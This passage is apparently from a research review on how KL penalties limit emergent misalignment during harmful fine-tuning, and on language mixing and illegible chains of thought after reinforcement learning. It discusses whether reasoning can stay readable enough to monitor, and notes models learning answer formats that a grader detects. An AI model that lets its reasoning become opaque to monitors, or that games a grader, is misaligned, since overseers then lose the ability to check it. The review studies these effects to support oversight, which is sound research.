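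In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm from spreading to other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Applying a KL penalty on these examples gave a better balance between learning the medical behavior and behaving well elsewhere than mixing them into the training data or using the more sophisticated methods they tried. Mixing teaches the model to reproduce the particular answers in the examples, whereas the penalty compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the original model's.

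With every method, better protection still meant learning less of the intended task. Protection also depended on which prompts the researchers chose. In a second experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became more likely to agree with users who were wrong about other mathematics and even about capital cities and medicine. On questions about greatest common divisors, only corrective examples on the same topic prevented this. Results in this experiment varied a lot between runs.

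*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a similar design in reinforcement learning. It applies the ordinary GRPO loss to some problems and uses a penalty to keep the model near its starting point on others, where concentrating further on a few answers would be risky. The paper describes the penalty as a way to prevent early drift, not to fully recover lost answers.

A penalty on the training prompts can also protect behavior on other prompts, because it reduces the change to the weights they share. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without such a penalty. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from one run per setting.

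| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90 percent of the harm on general questions, but also 31 to 62 percent of the behavior the training was meant to teach. It could interfere much more with learning a harmless task. When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty never exceeded 1 percent. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty. In a small GRPO test on math, a penalty at β = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 91 to 88 percent.

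Other results are less favorable to applying a KL penalty on the training prompts. *How to train your model organism* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning that gave models a social bias, and found no measurable improvement in how well they kept their other knowledge, though there were few runs to compare. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), mixing at least 0.5 percent of other text into math training gave higher accuracy on science questions than a KL penalty on the math prompts.

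Kaczér and colleagues also got their best balance by adding data. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5 percent of such data reduced harm on general questions about as much as the KL penalty did, or more, and the models still fully learned the trained behavior. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the KL penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread again.

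## Observed drift in the language of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before answering. RLVR rewards usually don't score the wording of the chain of thought, but that wording often changes during training. Under the tilted policy, wording that tends to accompany correct answers becomes more common overall, but its share of the correct responses to a given prompt stays the same.

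### Mixed languages

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward checked the answer and whether the reasoning was inside the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The paper attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages.

R1-Zero may therefore have inherited its language mixing from the base model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches in solutions to 500 math problems. On the Chinese versions, 32.2 percent of the base model's solutions mixed languages, compared with 10.9 percent of R1-Zero's. Li and colleagues disregard the base model's figure because that model rambled, and they always took each model's most likely next token, which could hide mixing that shows up in ordinary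 sampling. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that training made R1-Zero mix languages more.

For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of the reasoning's words that are in the target language. To test its effect, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the reasoning became steadily less consistent in language. Adding it kept the language consistent and left math scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

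Li and colleagues also followed a GRPO run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using English problems.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

They attribute the rise to GRPO reinforcing mixed responses because those scored higher. The closed form gives a rough check on whether this could explain the whole rise. If the score is the chance of a correct answer, mixed responses made up 0.25 × 0.438/0.320, or 34 percent, of the correct responses at the start. The filtered model would then mix languages about 34 percent of the time, not 100 percent. Mixing also kept spreading after step 1,200, when responses in one language scored slightly higher. The percentages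 are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample, and pooling easy and hard problems can distort the estimate. But the gap is wide enough that the correlation with reward probably explains only the start of the rise.

Mixing languages seems to help on some problems. QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model that mixes heavily. When Li and colleagues prevented it from using English on Chinese prompts, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 points, but its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam rose.

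*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a clearer case of reward driving the change. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on grade-school math problems translated into Ukrainian. At the start of training, the model reasoned mostly in Ukrainian. By the end, only 0.3 percent of its words were Ukrainian and nearly all the rest were English, while accuracy had risen from 54 to 71 percent. Three methods of favoring Ukrainian kept its share at 82 to 88 percent, but accuracy reached only 62 to 64 percent. In Chinese, which the model handles better, it barely switched languages.

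The difficulty of the problems also affected the language. A small Qwen model trained on the Korean version of the same problems still wrote 94 percent of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 percent.

Lowering the sampling temperature during the Ukrainian training from 1 to 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, left the reasoning 81 percent Ukrainian, with an accuracy of 66 percent. This result is hard to explain by reward alone, since the reward was the same in both runs. At the lower temperature, the model tried English less often early on, so GRPO had fewer English successes to reinforce.

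### Illegible passages

Some reasoning is strange in any language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an excerpt that the independent evaluator METR obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the line "Ear illusions." A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes o3, an earlier OpenAI model, writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

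The main systematic study is Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025). As Sullivan and Koller summarize it, frontier models sometimes write apparent nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing these passages considerably lowers the models' performance. That would suggest the passages help earn the reward.

However, Jose's results for DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on which company hosted the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with a different host, using the same 100 difficult science questions and automated grader.

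| Measure | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's copy produced more readable output and was more accurate, so the first was probably faulty. If so, bad hosting rather than training caused most of the gibberish in Jose's R1 sample. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, but suspected that its results for Qwen models depend less on the host.

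Deleting a passage also tests only whether having it is better than having no passage there. Legible reasoning in its place might have worked as well or better. Jose separately sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. If that result is sound, legibility is close to reward-neutral, and the tilted policy would keep roughly the reference model's mix of legible and illegible reasoning.

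### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller give the most formal account of the problem. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E_x[KL(P_human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

where P_human is the unknown distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write. This is a forward KL. It averages over human texts, so it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything a person might write.

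Their model of training is deliberately loose. An RLVR run is any sequence of policies whose average reward never falls, and a supervised run is any sequence whose cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of texts from the training distribution) never rises. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, the models and the supervised data all give every text nonzero probability.

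Theorem 1 states that language drift in RLVR has no upper limit. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always writes the least humanlike reasoning possible and then the best answer. Increasing the second policy's share makes drift grow without bound and never lowers the reward.

The theorem shows that such a sequence exists but doesn't show that gradient ascent would follow it. A sequence that improves the answers without changing the wording also counts as an RLVR run. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR allows drift but does not itself cause it.

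A KL penalty distinguishes between the two. Suppose the strange reasoning is 100 tokens long and the reference model gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always writes it has a KL divergence of at least 691 nats from the reference model, so its penalty is at least 0.69 points of reward at β = 0.001. If the reference model is right half the time, the filtered model is just as accurate and its penalty is 0.0007 points.

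By Theorem 2, drift in supervised training has a finite limit, because a model that nearly ruled out texts in the training distribution would have a very high cross-entropy. But the limit in the proof grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability among people and its probability in the training data. If each token of a 256-token text is twice as likely among people as in the training data, the ratio for that text is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which makes the limit so high that it rules out almost nothing.

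The theorem also concerns the distribution the training data are drawn from, whereas a real run fits a finite sample. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on forgetting, supervised training moved models much further from their starting point, measured in forward KL, than GRPO did. Theorems 1 and 2 compare worst cases, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

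By Theorem 3, loosening any cap on language drift raises the maximum possible reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that frontier developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable enough to monitor without losing performance.

The proof depends on the answers. A policy with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the forward KL is infinite. The wording of the reasoning need not change. For example, if people are right half the time whatever reasoning they write, a policy can copy their reasoning exactly and reach the highest reward by changing only the final answers.

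| Accuracy of the policy | Language drift (forward KL) | Reverse KL from human text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 99% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 99.9999% | 6.21 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 nats |

By this definition, the last policy has drifted infinitely far from human language, even though every word of its reasoning follows the distribution of human writing. Its reverse KL is only log 2, the usual −log A for a filtered model.

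Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people mostly get wrong, a policy that kept human reasoning but gave correct answers would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, so the words would have changed their meaning. But the policy could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, keeping only their correct attempts gives a policy that is always right and writes only solutions a person could have written. Its reverse KL from human text is 13.8 nats, but its language drift is still infinite.

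The reverse KL can still be large. If a solution needs 200 choices in a row that the reference model makes one time in ten, A is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the reverse KL is 461 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.46 points, less than the 1-point reward for a correct answer, so the optimal policy solves the problem. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 4.6 points, and the optimal policy almost never solves it.

Odd wording can also appear when successes are very rare. Suppose one in a billion of the reference model's attempts solves a problem with legible reasoning, and one in a million solves it with gibberish. The filtered model then writes gibberish 99.9 percent of the time. Requiring legible reasoning would then conflict with reward under a KL penalty, but the conflict would come from the reference model's tendencies, not from Theorem 3.

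Sullivan and Koller did not test Theorem 3 experimentally. Results elsewhere suggest that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance in some cases but not others. Llama scored 7 to 9 points lower when its reasoning was kept in Ukrainian. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and leads an outside reader to the same answer did not reduce accuracy.

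### Tasks the base model can and cannot do

RLVR permits drift but doesn't require it. To explain when it happens, Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it is a side effect of learning something new. On this account, if the base model can already do a task, training only has to make its existing solutions more frequent, so the wording stays the same. Training on a task the base model can't do has to find new behavior, and the wording changes too.

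Researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with DAPO and separately with supervised learning on the dataset's written solutions. They ran each combination of model and training method five times with different random seeds. To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from its start to nine tenths of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer. These readers did not see the question, and a guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The design draws partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method.

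| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The gap is the area between the two methods' legibility curves, and a negative gap means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. Accuracy before training counts a response as correct if its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often kept writing after answering and invented further questions. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering.

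The pattern fits the hypothesis. RLVR reasoning was less legible for the two models that found the task hard and about equally legible for Qwen. The signs of these differences stayed the same when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. To check that the models were using their reasoning, they also swapped in reasoning from other problems, which made the original answers less likely.

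With three models, though, difficulty is hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes Qwen from Llama and Gemma. More seriously, the comparison is between RLVR and supervised training, with no legibility score for the base models. Supervised training on clear written solutions could have made the reasoning easier to follow while RLVR left it much as it was. The results would then look the same even though RLVR had caused no drift from the reference model.

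The task was also less new to the models than the hypothesis requires. If all problems were equally hard, a model with 8 percent accuracy would produce at least one correct answer in a group of 64 samples more than 99 percent of the time, and the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model would be about 2.5 nats. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen math model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

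The drift in these experiments was mild. When asked about a $100 dog-grooming bill with a discount, one RLVR-trained Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the right answer of $70. This wording is careless, but it shows less drift than the GPT-5 excerpt.

### Weighing the explanations

If wording changes because it helps to earn reward, separate runs should change in the same direction, and preventing the change should lower accuracy. The switch from Ukrainian to English fits this account well, as do the formatting changes that Du and colleagues found inside a Qwen model, where reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for step breaks, operators and answer delimiters. Adding those features to the original model recovered about 80 percent of the gain in score, much of which came from putting answers where the grader could find them.

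If the drift is instead random, each run should drift in a different direction, because without a penalty nothing pulls the policy back to the reference wording. Legible reasoning should also work as well as the drifted kind. The o3 commenter favors this explanation because repeating "disclaim" is an inefficient way to think. Sullivan and Koller's sibling test offers some support, since Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised runs were. This is the best evidence so far that some drift is arbitrary, although the RLVR-trained readers may have been weaker at the task.

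Shared parameters can spread either kind of change. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives an example from the Qwen model trained on Korean math. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, 72 percent of the model's words were Korean after training on the easy problems, and 23 percent after training that included the hard ones. Those questions were not part of the training, so correlation with reward on each prompt can't account for the difference.

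Reward is the most likely trigger for language switching, with training dynamics and shared parameters pushing the change further than the closed form predicts. There is too little evidence to choose an explanation for the strange passages in frontier models.

### What outside observers cannot see

Outside researchers have samples of text from o3 or GPT-5 but don't know β, the reference model or the full reward, and several different training histories could produce the same text. OpenAI may have trained without a KL penalty, in which case the wording would have drifted away from the reference model. It may have used a strong KL penalty toward a reference model that already wrote this way after an earlier stage, in which case the wording would be inherited. Or the reward may have included a small length penalty, which at β = 0.001 would be enough to favor clipped phrases over full sentences.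 In that case the wording would never have been reward-neutral.

Even evaluators with special access depend on the developer for information about training. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its risk assessment partly on what OpenAI told it about training pressures. Academic papers can also omit details. Sullivan and Koller don't state a value of β, though DAPO as published has no KL penalty.

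R1-Zero is the most promising case for the reweighting test because DeepSeek disclosed its rewards, its β and the schedule for replacing the reference model, and researchers can run the base model. If R1-Zero's correct solutions mix languages about as often as the base model's correct, properly formatted solutions to the same problems, R1-Zero inherited the mixing from the base model, whereas a much higher rate would mean that training added it.
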